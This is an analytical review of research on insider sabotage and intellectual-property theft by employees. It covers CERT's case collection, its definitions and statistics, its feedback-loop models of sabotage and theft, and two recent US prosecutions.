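# Insider sabotage and theft by privileged users: what the case research shows

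## Who counts as an insider, and how the cases were collected

An insider is a person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's critical assets, meaning the people, information, technology and facilities it needs to do its work. Insiders include employees, contractors, consultants and the staff of a supplier who can log in to a client's systems. Insider-threat research is mostly about the few who do harm on purpose, such as an administrator who wipes his employer's servers or an engineer who takes designs to a competitor. They are hard to stop because firewalls, door badges and intrusion alarms exist mainly to keep strangers out, and insiders are already past these defences and often know where they are weak.

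Much of what researchers know about insider sabotage and theft comes from one collection of cases. The CERT programme, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, began it in 2001 with the US Secret Service, which investigates computer fraud. The collection contains over 3,000 incidents, according to the seventh edition of CERT's guide to managing insider risk (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). The conclusions it can support depend on whom the researchers counted as an insider and which cases they included.

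### The basic terms

Gardner and colleagues use the definition of an insider above. CERT's earlier wording was narrower. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) defined only the malicious insider, a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who "intentionally exceeded or misused" authorised access and so damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or systems. CERT has since widened its definition of insider threat to include unintentional harm and workplace violence. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), extends the term "insider" further, to anyone with knowledge of an organisation's resources, for instance someone who knows its pricing or strategy, whether or not they can log in to anything.

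A privileged user is an insider whose access lets them change systems, accounts or records that ordinary users cannot. System and database administrators are the standard examples.

Four controls come up often in this literature. Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present for a task, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. Audit logging means keeping a time-ordered record of who used a system and what they did, so that someone else can check it later.

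CERT sorts incidents into types. IT sabotage is the deliberate use of computer access to harm an organisation or a person. Theft of intellectual property covers designs, source code and other proprietary information. The Software Engineering Institute (2011), in slides on its case database, included industrial espionage by insiders in this type. The slides define fraud as unauthorised changes to an organisation's data for personal gain, or the theft of information that leads to fraud, such as identity theft. CERT treats national security espionage, the betrayal of a state's secrets, as a separate type. Unintentional harm involves no malice. CISA divides it into negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, and accident, such as sending a document to a competitor by mistyping an email address.

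The types overlap. One former vice president of sales copied his company's customer database, deleted it and took another job, which Cappelli and colleagues counted as both theft and sabotage. Motive also affects how cases are classified. When CERT's researchers looked for patterns in 118 theft and fraud cases, the cases divided by whether the insider wanted money or an advantage in a new job or business, rather than into theft and fraud. So a salesman who copies a customer list to sell it falls into a different class from one who copies the same list to take to his next employer.

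### Three hard examples

A system administrator whose employer has dismissed him but forgotten to close his account is an insider under all of these definitions, since each covers people who *had* access. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of sabotage and found that 59% of the insiders had already left the organisation. In 26% of cases, they could attack after leaving because the employer had not disabled their access. A definition restricted to current staff would exclude more than half of that sample. Whether the administrator is still a *privileged* user is debatable, because he has lost his authority but still has power over the system, and that power is what matters when judging the harm he can do.

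An outsider who logs in with an employee's stolen password may have the same access as the employee, but was never authorized to use it. Under CERT's definition this is an outside attack, although the employee may count as an unintentional insider if he typed the password into a fake login page. Cappelli and colleagues found that 24% of saboteurs had used another employee's username and password. These saboteurs still counted as insiders, because the definition applies to the person, not the account.

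Security vendors often define insiders differently. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), a news report on CISA's revision of its own guide, Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust sorts insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, the last involving stolen credentials. Rex Booth of SailPoint, another vendor, would also count AI agents that run inside a company. There is a practical argument for including stolen credentials, since a thief with a valid password looks much like an employee on the network. But the case research is largely about managers, missed promotions and notice periods, which don't apply to such a thief. Vendors' figures for "insider" incidents may therefore not be comparable with CERT's.

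The executive is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose the head of an AI company has the authority to order engineers to switch off logging on a model that only she uses. She gives the order, then does something harmful with the model. She is plainly an insider, but it is much less clear that an insider *incident* has occurred. The 2009 wording requires that she exceeded or misused her access, and she did not exceed it. She misused it if "misused" refers to the purpose of the access, but not if it refers only to permission. The people who would normally decide what the company's purposes are may well report to her.

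The 2021 wording removes that difficulty because it only requires that someone use their access in a way that could negatively affect the organisation. But apart from sabotage aimed at an individual, CERT's definitions and CISA's general one concern harm to the organisation. None of them clearly covers an executive who harms customers, rivals or the public while the company prospers.

The corpus does include executives, but their offences are simpler. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who wrote cheques to himself, changed the payee names in the accounting system and altered bank statements to match. He was sentenced to over two years in prison and had to pay $400,000 in restitution. His case is easy to classify because he was not entitled to do any of this. It seems right to call the executive in the hard example an insider too, but that label alone does not mean that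 findings about clerks and administrators apply to her.

### Working backwards from the harm

The Insider Threat Study, a joint project of the Secret Service and CERT, covered incidents in the United States between 1996 and 2002. Each case had to involve an insider who intentionally exceeded or misused access to a network, system or data in a way that affected the organisation's security. The organisation also had to belong to a critical infrastructure sector, a government category that includes banking, telecommunications, energy, public health and the defence industry. The researchers found 150 cases by searching news and court databases and reviewing computer fraud cases that the Secret Service had investigated. The first report, in 2004, covered 23 incidents in banking and finance, and the sabotage report followed in 2005.

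The National Threat Assessment Center did the Secret Service's part of the work. It had previously studied how to recognise people who might turn violent before they did so, and its researchers used the same approach here. For each case, the team started with the harm and traced events back to when the insider first had the idea, noting what the person had done and said, online and offline.

One of the sabotage cases illustrates this. An employee who had already resigned changed all of a company's administrative passwords and deleted its billing system and two internal databases. He got in through bogus accounts he had created earlier. Before he created them, he had resigned, and the owner had let him keep email access as a paying customer. He had also expressed an intent to harm the company in emails to a relative and a former coworker. Earlier still, he had told his employer in writing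 that he would do part of his job "with very little effort and no attention to detail".

To make the cases countable, the researchers answered several hundred questions about each one. The questions covered the incident itself, how the organisation detected it and identified the insider, any planning or talk beforehand, the damage, and how the organisation and the police responded. They also covered the insider's background and technical skill. The answers came from investigative files, court records, news articles and interviews. For the sabotage report, the team interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, but only one of the insiders. The coders therefore learned about the saboteurs' feelings and motives mostly from people who had investigated them or been harmed by them.

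Many questions went unanswered in some of the case files. Keeney and colleagues calculated each percentage using only the cases with an answer, and flagged any question that had no answer in more than a tenth of the cases. For example, they had ages for 43 of the 49 insiders and disciplinary records for 42.

Tracing an attack backwards works well for reconstructing how it came about, but less well for finding out which behaviour predicts an attack. The coders already know the outcome, and they don't study colleagues who wrote equally rude emails but never attacked. Keeney and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, that their cases "may or may not be representative" of those that never reached the media, the courts or the Secret Service.

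### From 150 cases to over 3,000

The original study did not require a conviction, and about a fifth of its 49 saboteurs had none. Of the 49, 90% faced criminal charges, and 88% of those charged were found guilty or pleaded guilty or no contest. One saboteur, a city employee, was passed over for promotion to finance director and deleted files from two computers the day before the new director took office. Nobody charged him, and the city let him resign.

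CERT kept collecting cases after the joint study, and by January 2009 Cappelli and colleagues had about 250, roughly 100 of them from 2003 to 2007. They analysed 190 and left out the rest, which either lacked sufficient information or were still before the courts. A technical report from the Software Engineering Institute (2011) gives more than 550 cases. *Insider Threat Database Structure*, an appendix to *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012), gives more than 700. By then CERT described every insider in the database as someone a US court had found guilty.

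Gardner and colleagues state a looser rule for their 3,000 cases, requiring a conviction or a finding of liability in a criminal or civil action. Including civil cases can bring in disputes that no prosecutor took up, and civil courts require less proof. Neither of the later rules fits the city employee. Either CERT removed cases like his at some point or its descriptions of the corpus are approximate. Either way, the entry rules affect which findings readers can trust, especially those on how often insiders get away with it.

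Case counts by type exist for several dates, but each covers only part of the collection. The table compares the counts in the 2009 guide with those in the Software Engineering Institute's 2011 slides. The categories do not match exactly, because the 2009 guide classified theft and fraud by motive.

| Type of incident | 2009 guide | 2011 slides |
|---|---|---|
| IT sabotage | 80 | 134 |
| Fraud (2009: theft or modification for financial gain) | 77 | 248 |
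| Theft of intellectual property (2009: theft for business advantage) | 24 | 84 |
| Miscellaneous | 17 | 54 |
| National security espionage | left out | 120 |
| Cases behind the chart | 190, of which 8 count under two types | 640, if no case counts twice |

Sabotage makes up 42% of CERT's cases in 2009 and 21% in 2011, or 26% excluding espionage. The drop probably reflects which cases CERT was collecting, since insiders are very unlikely to have changed their habits that much in two years. Neither percentage is therefore an estimate of how common sabotage is among insider incidents generally.

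In the 2021 guide, the chart of incident types covers theft of intellectual property, fraud and sabotage, and uses 1,314 cases. The chart of financial losses uses 1,179 and the chart of victims' industries 1,515, so each of the three covers about half of the 3,000 incidents or less. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) suggests how the numbers shrink. Its statistics include only malicious insiders in US incidents with public information, and exclude cases that a court dismissed or the parties settled. Most of the remaining incidents went through federal criminal courts. Its percentages imply a base of about 1,100 insiders.

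The Software Engineering Institute's *Our Research* page lists two CERT tools, both from February 2024, that organisations can use to assess their own insider risk. *Getting the Most Out of Your Insider Risk Data with IIDES* (2025), a podcast from the Institute, introduced the Insider Incident Data Expression Standard, a common format for recording incidents. According to GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection*, the format should let organisations remove identifying details from their cases and share them. If organisations adopt it, researchers could eventually see incidents that never reached court, which would improve the evidence more than many more convictions would.

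### The other "CERT dataset"

Computer scientists who write about "the CERT dataset" usually mean a separate, synthetic dataset that CERT also released. It contains no real cases, only simulated logs of logins, emails, web visits and file copying by invented employees, a few of whom are malicious insiders. Developers use it to test software designed to detect those insiders. The two datasets are easy to confuse. Packt's *Insider threat detection*, part of a machine-learning textbook, calls the simulation "the insider risk database of the CERT Program", a phrase that would also describe the real corpus.

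Gardner and colleagues list synthetic generation as one of several ways to get data on insiders, note that such methods run into problems of sensitivity or validity, and prefer to collect real incidents. Even when a simulated attack is modelled on a real one, its designer has decided in advance what the insider does and what traces the attack leaves. If a program catches 95% of the planted insiders, its developers learn something about the program, but not how often employers catch real insiders or what real insiders do beforehand.

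## Sabotage by technical staff

Researchers have examined the 49 acts of sabotage in the joint Secret Service and CERT study more closely than any other real cases. Keeney and colleagues described who the saboteurs were, what had angered them, how they behaved beforehand and how they got into the systems they damaged. Most were technical staff who attacked after a conflict with their employer, and more than half were no longer authorized to use the network. The percentages are based only on cases with data, at most 49, so each person accounts for at least two percentage points.

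### Who the saboteurs were

Most of the insiders (86%) held technical jobs. System administrators were the largest group, at 38%, followed by programmers at 21%, and engineers and IT specialists at 14% each. The others included editors, managers, auditors and two customer service representatives. Of all the insiders, 96% were men and 30% had an arrest record. Their ages ranged from 17 to 60, with an average of 32. Keeney and colleagues rightly warned against drawing a demographic profile from these figures, which mean little without comparable figures for technical staff who never committed sabotage.

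Of the 46 employers whose size the researchers knew, 19 had 100 employees or fewer. In a company that small, one person may run the whole network, and nobody else may understand it well enough to check the work.

Among the 59% who had already left, 48% had been fired, 38% had resigned and 7% had been laid off. An employer that worries only about the people it dismisses would therefore overlook more than a third of the leavers in this sample.

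### Grievance and revenge

In this literature, a grievance is an insider's belief that the organisation or someone in it has wronged them. Keeney and colleagues found a grievance in 85% of cases, and nearly all were about work. A particular event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of cases. The most common trigger was dismissal (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. More than half of the insiders had several motives, and 41% wanted to settle a particular complaint.

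The time between the event and the attack varied widely. One company told a graphic artist, who had also built its website, that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. He logged in from outside later that day and defaced the site. Another case took years to develop, and the employee's grievance seems to have been justified. A database specialist with more than four years of excellent reviews complained to human resources that her male supervisor and coworkers made sexual remarks and overrode her technical decisions. Human resources did nothing. Her reviews worsened, the organisation demoted her and later suspended her for insubordination, and she resigned. Two months into her next job, she learned that her old employer had forwarded only the negative reviews. She used a shared account to delete critical data from her old employer's system. The backups happened to have failed, so 115 employees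 spent 1,800 hours re-entering the data.

Some insiders attack for reasons other than revenge. One well-respected employee cut cables and reformatted disks on his own project to hide that he was missing his deadlines. An organization's only system administrator quit without warning and refused to hand over the passwords until it met his financial demands.

The figures on motive are also less reliable than those on job titles, because they rest mostly on what investigators and employers said. Revenge is an obvious explanation for an employer to give when someone it has just fired attacks its systems. That explanation may usually be correct, but a researcher coding the case from the employer's account has little chance of finding out when it isn't.

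### What they did beforehand

A precursor is anything observable before the harm that might have served as a warning. In 80% of cases, the insider's conduct had already worried someone, for instance because he was late, argued with coworkers or did poor work. He usually faced consequences for this conduct, but only 31% of the insiders had a formal disciplinary record.

Keeney and colleagues found that 62% of the insiders had made plans to harm the organisation. In 47% of cases the insider took an overt step to prepare, such as stealing copies of backups, and in 27% that step was technical. In 31% of cases other people, most often coworkers, knew something of the insider's plans, intentions or activities. A fifth of the insiders made direct threats, but only one of them communicated a threat to its target.

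The case of one network manager in the sample shows why such warnings may go unreported. He left work whenever his managers were away, set up a webcam to watch his colleagues from home, and showed one of them office equipment he intended to take. Coworkers attributed most of this to his being a "weird tech guy". They also feared for their own jobs after recent changes in management, and kept quiet. After the company dismissed him and stopped payment on his severance cheque, he phoned a coworker and said he had hidden ways into the network and would use them to take it down. The coworker told nobody. The attack cut off the company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days. The company's vice president of information services first heard about the phone call years later, on a conference call with the researchers.

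Whether employers should act on such signs depends on how many harmless employees show them too, which a study of attackers alone cannot reveal.

### How they got in

Employers had given 57% of the insiders system administrator access on hiring them, and another 33% some other kind of privileged access. At the time of the attack, only 43% of all the insiders had authorised access of any kind. Another 26% were unauthorised, but their employers had never closed their access. The remaining 31% got in even though their employers had closed their access.

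The second figure is more surprising. Some of these people knew a colleague's password or the password to a shared team account. In 65% of the 26 cases with information on this point, the organisation had not changed shared passwords when an employee left. Other insiders had created secret accounts while they still had the privileges to do so. One software engineer had logged in from home a few days before his employer disabled his access and fired him. This blocked new connections but left the existing one open, and he used it to delete files from the manufacturing system. Another man had lost his job on a cancer research project, and his card no longer opened the building's door. An employee who assumed the card was faulty let him in, and he deleted 18 months of data.

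Across the whole sample, 33% of the insiders used someone else's username and password, 20% used an unauthorised account they had created, and 30% used their own credentials. More than half of the attacks came entirely from outside the building, and 58% took place at night, at weekends or on holidays.

Few of the attacks required great skill. In 61% of cases the insider relied on simple means, such as ordinary system commands, talking someone into helping, or walking up to an unlocked machine. The rest used scripts or more specialised tools, including logic bombs, which are hidden instructions that do damage at a set time or when a certain event occurs. The insiders' main advantage was knowing where the important data was, who had copies and which ways into the system were unprotected.

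Privileged users could also tamper with the evidence. In the same study's report on government agencies, Kowalski, Conway and colleagues (2008) described a network administrator who planted a logic bomb and then altered the logs to frame his supervisor. The agency put the supervisor on leave. The administrator came under suspicion only after he began to behave oddly and investigators traced stolen office items to him.

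### The defence manufacturer

These elements combined in the case of a system administrator at a defence manufacturer who had built the company's computer network and ran it alone. As the company prospered, his role shrank, and he resented it. Keeney and colleagues do not name him or the company.

He began by moving the software that supported the company's manufacturing onto a single server. This could have looked routine, since administrators often centralise software to make it easier to maintain. He then intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. An appendix to the study describes what is very probably the same case and identifies the coworker as the human resources manager, who was already involved in plans to fire him.

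The company dismissed him for being abusive to his coworkers. By then he had planted a logic bomb, which went off after he left and deleted the software from the server. With the tapes gone, the company had no other copy. It estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

By the day he was dismissed, the attack no longer depended on his access, so closing his accounts promptly could not have prevented the damage. The company's last good chance to prevent it came earlier, when he took the tapes, but the person who knew about that was the one he had frightened. The case also shows how much judgement it takes to identify a "triggering event". A coder could reasonably record the dismissal, which came shortly before the damage, or the reduction in his role, which apparently led him to prepare the attack before he was dismissed.

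The case is memorable partly because it is extreme. Only one organisation in the study reported losses above $10 million, while 42% lost $20,000 or less.

### CERT's model of how sabotage develops

The 2005 study counted features of the cases one at a time. In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) tried to show how those features affect each other over time. They used 30 of the 49 cases because the files on the other 19 did not contain enough information.

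They began with seven observations about the 30 cases.

| Observation | Share of modelled cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The insider had a personal predisposition to such behaviour | 100% | Addiction, bullying, past arrests |
| The insider had an unmet expectation | 100% | A low bonus, a missed promotion, reduced authority |
| A stressful event came before the attack | 97% | A reprimand, a demotion, a divorce |
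| Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour | 97% | Conflicts, absences, mood swings |
| The employer missed technical warning signs | 87% | Downloaded hacking tools, missing backups |
| The insider created a way in that the employer did not know about | 75% | A secret account |
| The insider exploited weak access controls | 93% | Unattended computers left logged in |

(Since 75% of 30 is not a whole number, that figure must rest on fewer cases.)

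The model uses system dynamics, which represents a problem as variables joined by arrows. Each arrow shows that a change in one variable moves another in the same or the opposite direction. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a feedback loop. A loop with an odd number of opposite-direction arrows is called balancing, and it resists change, as a thermostat does. A loop with an even number, or none, is called reinforcing, and it amplifies change, as in an epidemic.

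The path to sabotage starts with an employee's expectations. Suppose an administrator keeps personal files on the company's servers and nobody objects. He comes to feel entitled to this freedom and expects more of it. Under lax management his expectations keep growing, because each one the company meets raises the next. Then a change, such as a new supervisor who enforces the written policy, leaves him with much less freedom than he expected, and he becomes disgruntled.

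The disgruntled employee behaves badly, perhaps by arguing or missing days, and his manager sanctions him. In the model, the sanction may curb the bad behaviour, as the manager intends (a balancing loop), or it may make the employee angrier, leading to worse behaviour and further sanctions (a reinforcing loop). Moore and colleagues thought the outcome depended largely on the employee's predispositions. One administrator in the 2005 study escalated this way very quickly. His company reprimanded him and disabled his accounts. The next business day he came in to resign, but first he got to a restricted workstation and planted code that later wiped three servers.

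Disgruntlement can also lead to technical preparation. An insider who creates a secret account gains access his employer doesn't know about, which makes his next step easier to hide. If he was afraid of being caught, he may then grow bolder and prepare further.

Employers also create hidden routes when they forget what access they have granted. During a busy period, a manager might give a developer the administrator password and keep no record of it. If the manager then leaves, nobody in the company knows that the developer can log in as an administrator. The developer got this access legitimately, but will still have it after being dismissed unless someone changes the password. This part of the model largely explains the 31% who got in after their employers had shut them out.

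The last part of the model is what Moore and colleagues call the trust trap. Managers who trust their staff tend to let monitoring lapse. With less monitoring they discover fewer warning signs, so the risk appears lower and they trust their staff even more, which makes this a reinforcing loop. Meanwhile the actual risk may be rising, since it depends on what the insider is doing, whether or not managers notice.

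Together, the loops describe an employer that may not be able to dismiss someone safely, because it has lost track of how he can get in, has made him angrier with reprimands, and doesn't know what sabotage he may have prepared. Moore and colleagues recommended setting clear expectations from the start, offering help such as counselling as well as discipline, and finding and closing every access route before telling an employee he is fired.

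### What a model of known saboteurs can show

The model is a useful account of how an attack *can* develop. Each loop corresponds to something the researchers saw in real case files. Some of the advice that follows from the model, such as changing shared passwords, is cheap to follow and sensible however strong the loops are.

It is much weaker as a guide to what usually happens, as the loops about sanctions show. Suppose that employers reprimand 1,000 disgruntled administrators, that 999 of them calm down or leave quietly, and that one wipes a server. Only the last one enters the case files, which will show a reprimand followed by an attack. If the reprimands had prevented 20 other attacks, the files would look the same. The data therefore support the claim that sanctions sometimes precede sabotage, and perhaps that they sometimes provoke it, but cannot establish whether sanctions do more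 harm than good. The same problem applies to the trust trap, because the sample leaves out trusting employers who were never attacked.

Some of the observations are also true almost by definition. Moore and colleagues define a personal predisposition as a characteristic historically linked to malicious insider behaviour. Their examples include drug addiction and arrests, but also panic attacks, seizure disorders and poor personal hygiene. Finding a predisposition in all 30 cases is not very impressive when the list is that broad and the coder already knows that the person attacked. If the database specialist with the harassment complaint was one of the 30, the researchers must have found one in her too. "Unmet expectation" has a similar problem, since it would be hard to find an employee of several years who had none.

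The choice of the 30 cases probably made the pattern look stronger. In the full sample of 49, 80% of the insiders (about 39) had caused concern beforehand, compared with 97% (29) of the 30 with the fullest files. That leaves roughly 10 of the other 19, or about half. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two reports worded the question slightly differently. Either the thinner files omitted warning signs that had occurred, or a fair number of saboteurs gave no sign that anyone noticed, and the modelling left many of them out.

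Moore and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that findings from this kind of case comparison cannot be generalised with any confidence to a larger population, and that they based their recommendations on expert opinion because the case files rarely showed whether a countermeasure had worked. They claimed only that the model could support imprecise, conditional projections, such as that the problem should be smaller if an employer takes a certain step than it would have been otherwise.

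CERT's training workshops taught the model through the story of Ian, a system administrator at a computer company called iAssemble, who loses out on a promotion and destroys the software he wrote. The story is fictional because the real files were too sensitive to use. It was written to be representative of the cases studied, so its neat fit with the model is not further evidence for the model.

### Two recent prosecutions

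The original cases are now more than twenty years old. Two recent American prosecutions provide a limited test of whether the pattern still appears. Both became known because they went to court, so they can show that this kind of sabotage still happens but not how common it is.

Davis Lu was a software developer at Eaton, a power management company, from 2007 to 2019. According to TechNadu's *Chinese National Sentenced to Four Years for Kill-Switch Code Deployment* (2025), a corporate realignment reduced his responsibilities and system access, and he then began sabotaging the company's network. His code overloaded servers and deleted coworkers' profiles. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock other employees out if the company disabled his account. PC Gamer reported that the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop on 9 September 2019. The lockout began when the company disabled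 his account.

Prosecutors charged Lu in April 2021, and a jury convicted him in March 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). He did not plead guilty, although PC Gamer's headline uses the word "admitted". In August 2025 a court sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* put the company's losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

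Lu fits the older pattern closely. He was a technical employee with a long record at the company, he lost status, and he prepared his attack in advance. His case also illustrates the model's warning about dismissals unusually directly, because disabling his account, the standard precaution, set off the damage. Unlike most of the 49, he did much of the harm while still employed and authorised to use the network. The published accounts contain little about whether his conduct had worried anyone before that, so they cannot be used to test the claims about behavioural warning signs.

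The case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter fits less well. The twin brothers worked for a Washington contractor that hosted data for US government agencies. TechSpot names the company as Opexus. According to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, issued in May 2026, the company fired both of them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. They began to retaliate immediately, and over several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information and destroyed evidence of what they had done.

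Information Age's *Double trouble* (2026) reported that the company took the usual precaution of deactivating Sohaib's access during the meeting but left Muneeb's open, and that Muneeb then issued commands for 56 minutes. The same mistake accounted for 26% of the attacks in the 2005 study.

A grand jury indicted both brothers in November 2025. The US Department of Justice said at the time that the indictment attributed the deletions themselves to Muneeb. Sohaib went to trial, and on 7 May 2026 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faced up to 21 years in prison, and his sentencing was set for 9 September 2026.

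The dismissal clearly triggered the deletions, and retaliation was the likely motive. But the public record doesn't show the slowly growing disgruntlement that is central to CERT's model. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiracies involving wire fraud and unauthorised access to computers. On 1 February 2025, seventeen days before the company fired them, Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint with a federal agency and gave it to Muneeb, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that a grievance against the company motivated this earlier misuse. A manager watching for resentment could easily have missed it, but a check of court records would have revealed the convictions.

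## Theft of intellectual property: the entitled individual and the ambitious leader

Resentment is a less reliable sign of insider theft of designs, source code or customer lists than of insider sabotage. CERT's researchers found one pattern in almost every sabotage case, but no single pattern fitted the thefts. InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a chapter from CERT's 2012 book, describes two overlapping patterns of theft, with the cases split "just about 50/50" between them. The Entitled Independent feels that the work belongs to him, acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or his own business. The Ambitious Leader recruits other insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as launching a rival product.

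Most saboteurs had a quarrel with their employer first, but a contented engineer with an offer from a competitor can have reason to steal without one. The crimes probably differ in this way because sabotage brings an insider little except revenge, while stolen information is useful to almost anyone who is changing jobs. Thieves also differ in how much they can access. An engineer who can already open every file he wants has no reason to involve anyone else, but one who can open only half of them must widen his own access or find a colleague who can open the rest.

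### Three samples from one database

Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2009), in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*, based the first version of their two-pattern model on 35 cases. They searched court databases and news reports for thefts that were committed and prosecuted in the United States and documented well enough to reconstruct. They excluded insiders who sold the information. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, revised the model using 48 cases, 27 of them Independents and 21 Leaders. They included sellers this time, who made up only 10% of the Leader cases.

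A third study, *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011), counted technical details in 50 of the 64 theft cases then in CERT's database. It used the cases likely to have left traces that monitoring software could detect. All three samples come from the same collection and very probably share many cases, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

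Researchers who knew the cases arrived at the two types through long group discussions. Moore and colleagues acknowledged this in 2011, added that the cases could be divided in other ways, and repeated the warning against generalising that came with the sabotage model. They did not report asking a second team to sort the same cases, which would have shown whether other readers see the same two types.

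### The Entitled Independent

The pattern starts with an employee who wants to contribute. As he puts more time into a product, more of it becomes his work and he increasingly regards it as his own, which leads him to put in still more time. Moore and colleagues drew this as a reinforcing loop and thought it developed in people already inclined to feel entitled. Ordinary praise can strengthen the loop. One of the researchers met an employee at significant risk who had heard that his efforts had saved the company "millions of dollars".

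Then he is disappointed or sees an opportunity. The company refuses him a raise, a promotion or a move to another office, or it threatens layoffs. He loses interest in contributing, feels less loyal and looks for another job. Once a competitor makes him an offer, he has an obvious use for the information. After one company denied an employee a raise, he stole its client database and, as he left, threatened to put the company out of business.

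That sequence makes a good story, but only 33% of the Independents, or nine people, had shown signs of dissatisfaction. For the other 18 the new job, or just the prospect of leaving, has to explain the theft without any help from a refused request. Many of them had no clear use in mind either. In 37% of the cases the insider took the information in case he ever needed it. (The 2009 paper put this share at 80% in one place and 44% in another.)

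The last step is the theft, which usually involves little planning and happens close to departure. About half of the Independents (52%) stole within a month of resigning, and only 19% had started more than a month before they left. Few of them (22%) lied about it. One who did told his manager that he had no job to go to, although he had already told a coworker about his new post at a competitor.

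CERT's researchers took the lack of deception as a sign of entitlement, reasoning that people don't hide what they believe is theirs. Another explanation is that many of the Independents had little to cover up, because they were copying files they opened every day. In the 2009 sample, 67% of them had authorised access to everything they stole.

The evidence for the sense of ownership is generally thin. Moore and colleagues supported it with the finding that 60% of the Independents took information that they had helped to develop *or* for which they had signed an intellectual property agreement. Helping to write a program might make someone feel that he owns it, but signing an agreement that assigns it to the company should make him aware that he doesn't. Only 37% of the Independents had helped to develop what they took, compared with 62% of the Leaders, so the trait that gives the Independents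 their name was more common among the Leaders. The 2011 paper's conclusion reverses this comparison, contradicting its own table.

The programmers provide better evidence. Hanley and colleagues found that insiders who took source code often claimed to own what they had written. For example, two contract developers demanded that a company stop using certain programs after their contracts ended. The company kept using them. It had also forgotten to close the developers' remote access, which they used to download the code. Because they made their demand before the theft, their claim of ownership is more convincing than one a thief first makes in court. But only 20% of the 50 cases involved source code.

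### The Ambitious Leader

The Leader pattern begins the same way but without the dissatisfaction, and the insider has a larger purpose. Of the 21 Leader cases in 2011, 52% involved specific plans for a competing product or for drawing clients away, and 38% involved helping a competitor that the insider planned to join. In one case, the head of public finance at a securities firm had his staff collect documents for a competitor. Over one weekend he sent in resignation letters for himself and each of his recruits, and they all started work at the competitor the following week.

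To prepare for the theft, the insiders set up a new business in 43% of the Leader cases, coordinated with a competitor in 43% and gathered information in advance in 38%. Many also had to widen their access, because in 52% of the cases the lead insider was authorised to see only part of what the plan required. One woman had been passing documents to a company abroad for almost two years. A few weeks before she left the country, she asked her supervisor for a special project that would let her see more sensitive material.

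Insiders get information they cannot access themselves mainly by recruiting colleagues. In the model, the more finely a company divides access, the more people and coordination a theft requires. Moore and colleagues added a reinforcing loop in which insiders who have put time into a plan find it harder to abandon. They based the loop on psychological research into sunk costs and could not confirm that it operated in their cases, though at least one looks like an example. A woman hunting for a job met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant to send him anything at first, but as the friendship grew she sent more and more of her employer's confidential information.

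CERT used the word "leader" loosely. In this last example, the leader was an outsider, and the only insider was the person he recruited. Nine of the full set of 48 cases (about 19%) involved collusion between two or more insiders. Even if all nine were Leader cases, the other 12 Leader cases had only one insider.

Moore and colleagues placed all twelve cases in which the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or company in the Leader group, because they considered a desire to help another country an "implicit recruitment". CERT's researchers did not keep to that rule. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) studied 29 thefts meant to benefit foreign organisations and classed 10 of the thieves as Entitled Independents. The main difference between the two groups was contact with the beneficiary. All 18 insiders whose foreign beneficiary knew about the theft or took part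 in it fitted the Leader pattern, while most of those who acted on their own initiative did not.

In 22 of the 29 cases, the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth. CERT attributed this to loyalty, but people also tend to have contacts and job prospects in the country they come from. The figure does not show that employees born abroad are more likely to steal, because the study did not count employees who stole nothing. The foreign cases matter to companies partly because they cost, on average, four times as much as domestic thefts.

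The table gives the main comparisons from the 2011 revision.

| Feature | Entitled Independents (27 cases) | Ambitious Leaders (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of job dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Started stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Stole within own area of work | 74% | 86% |
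| Helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Ignored an intellectual property agreement | 41% | 48% |
| Used explicit deception | 22% | 43% |

### Timing, access and channels

The best-known finding from these studies is that insiders tend to steal around the time they leave. Across both types, 56% stole within a month of departure in the 2011 sample, and 65% of all the insiders had already accepted another job or started a competing company. The figure for the final month is uncertain because the 2009 paper gave 65% in its main text and 37% in its appendix, and Collins and colleagues described the period as 30 days before or after leaving. The data support only a rough estimate that about half stole around the time they left.

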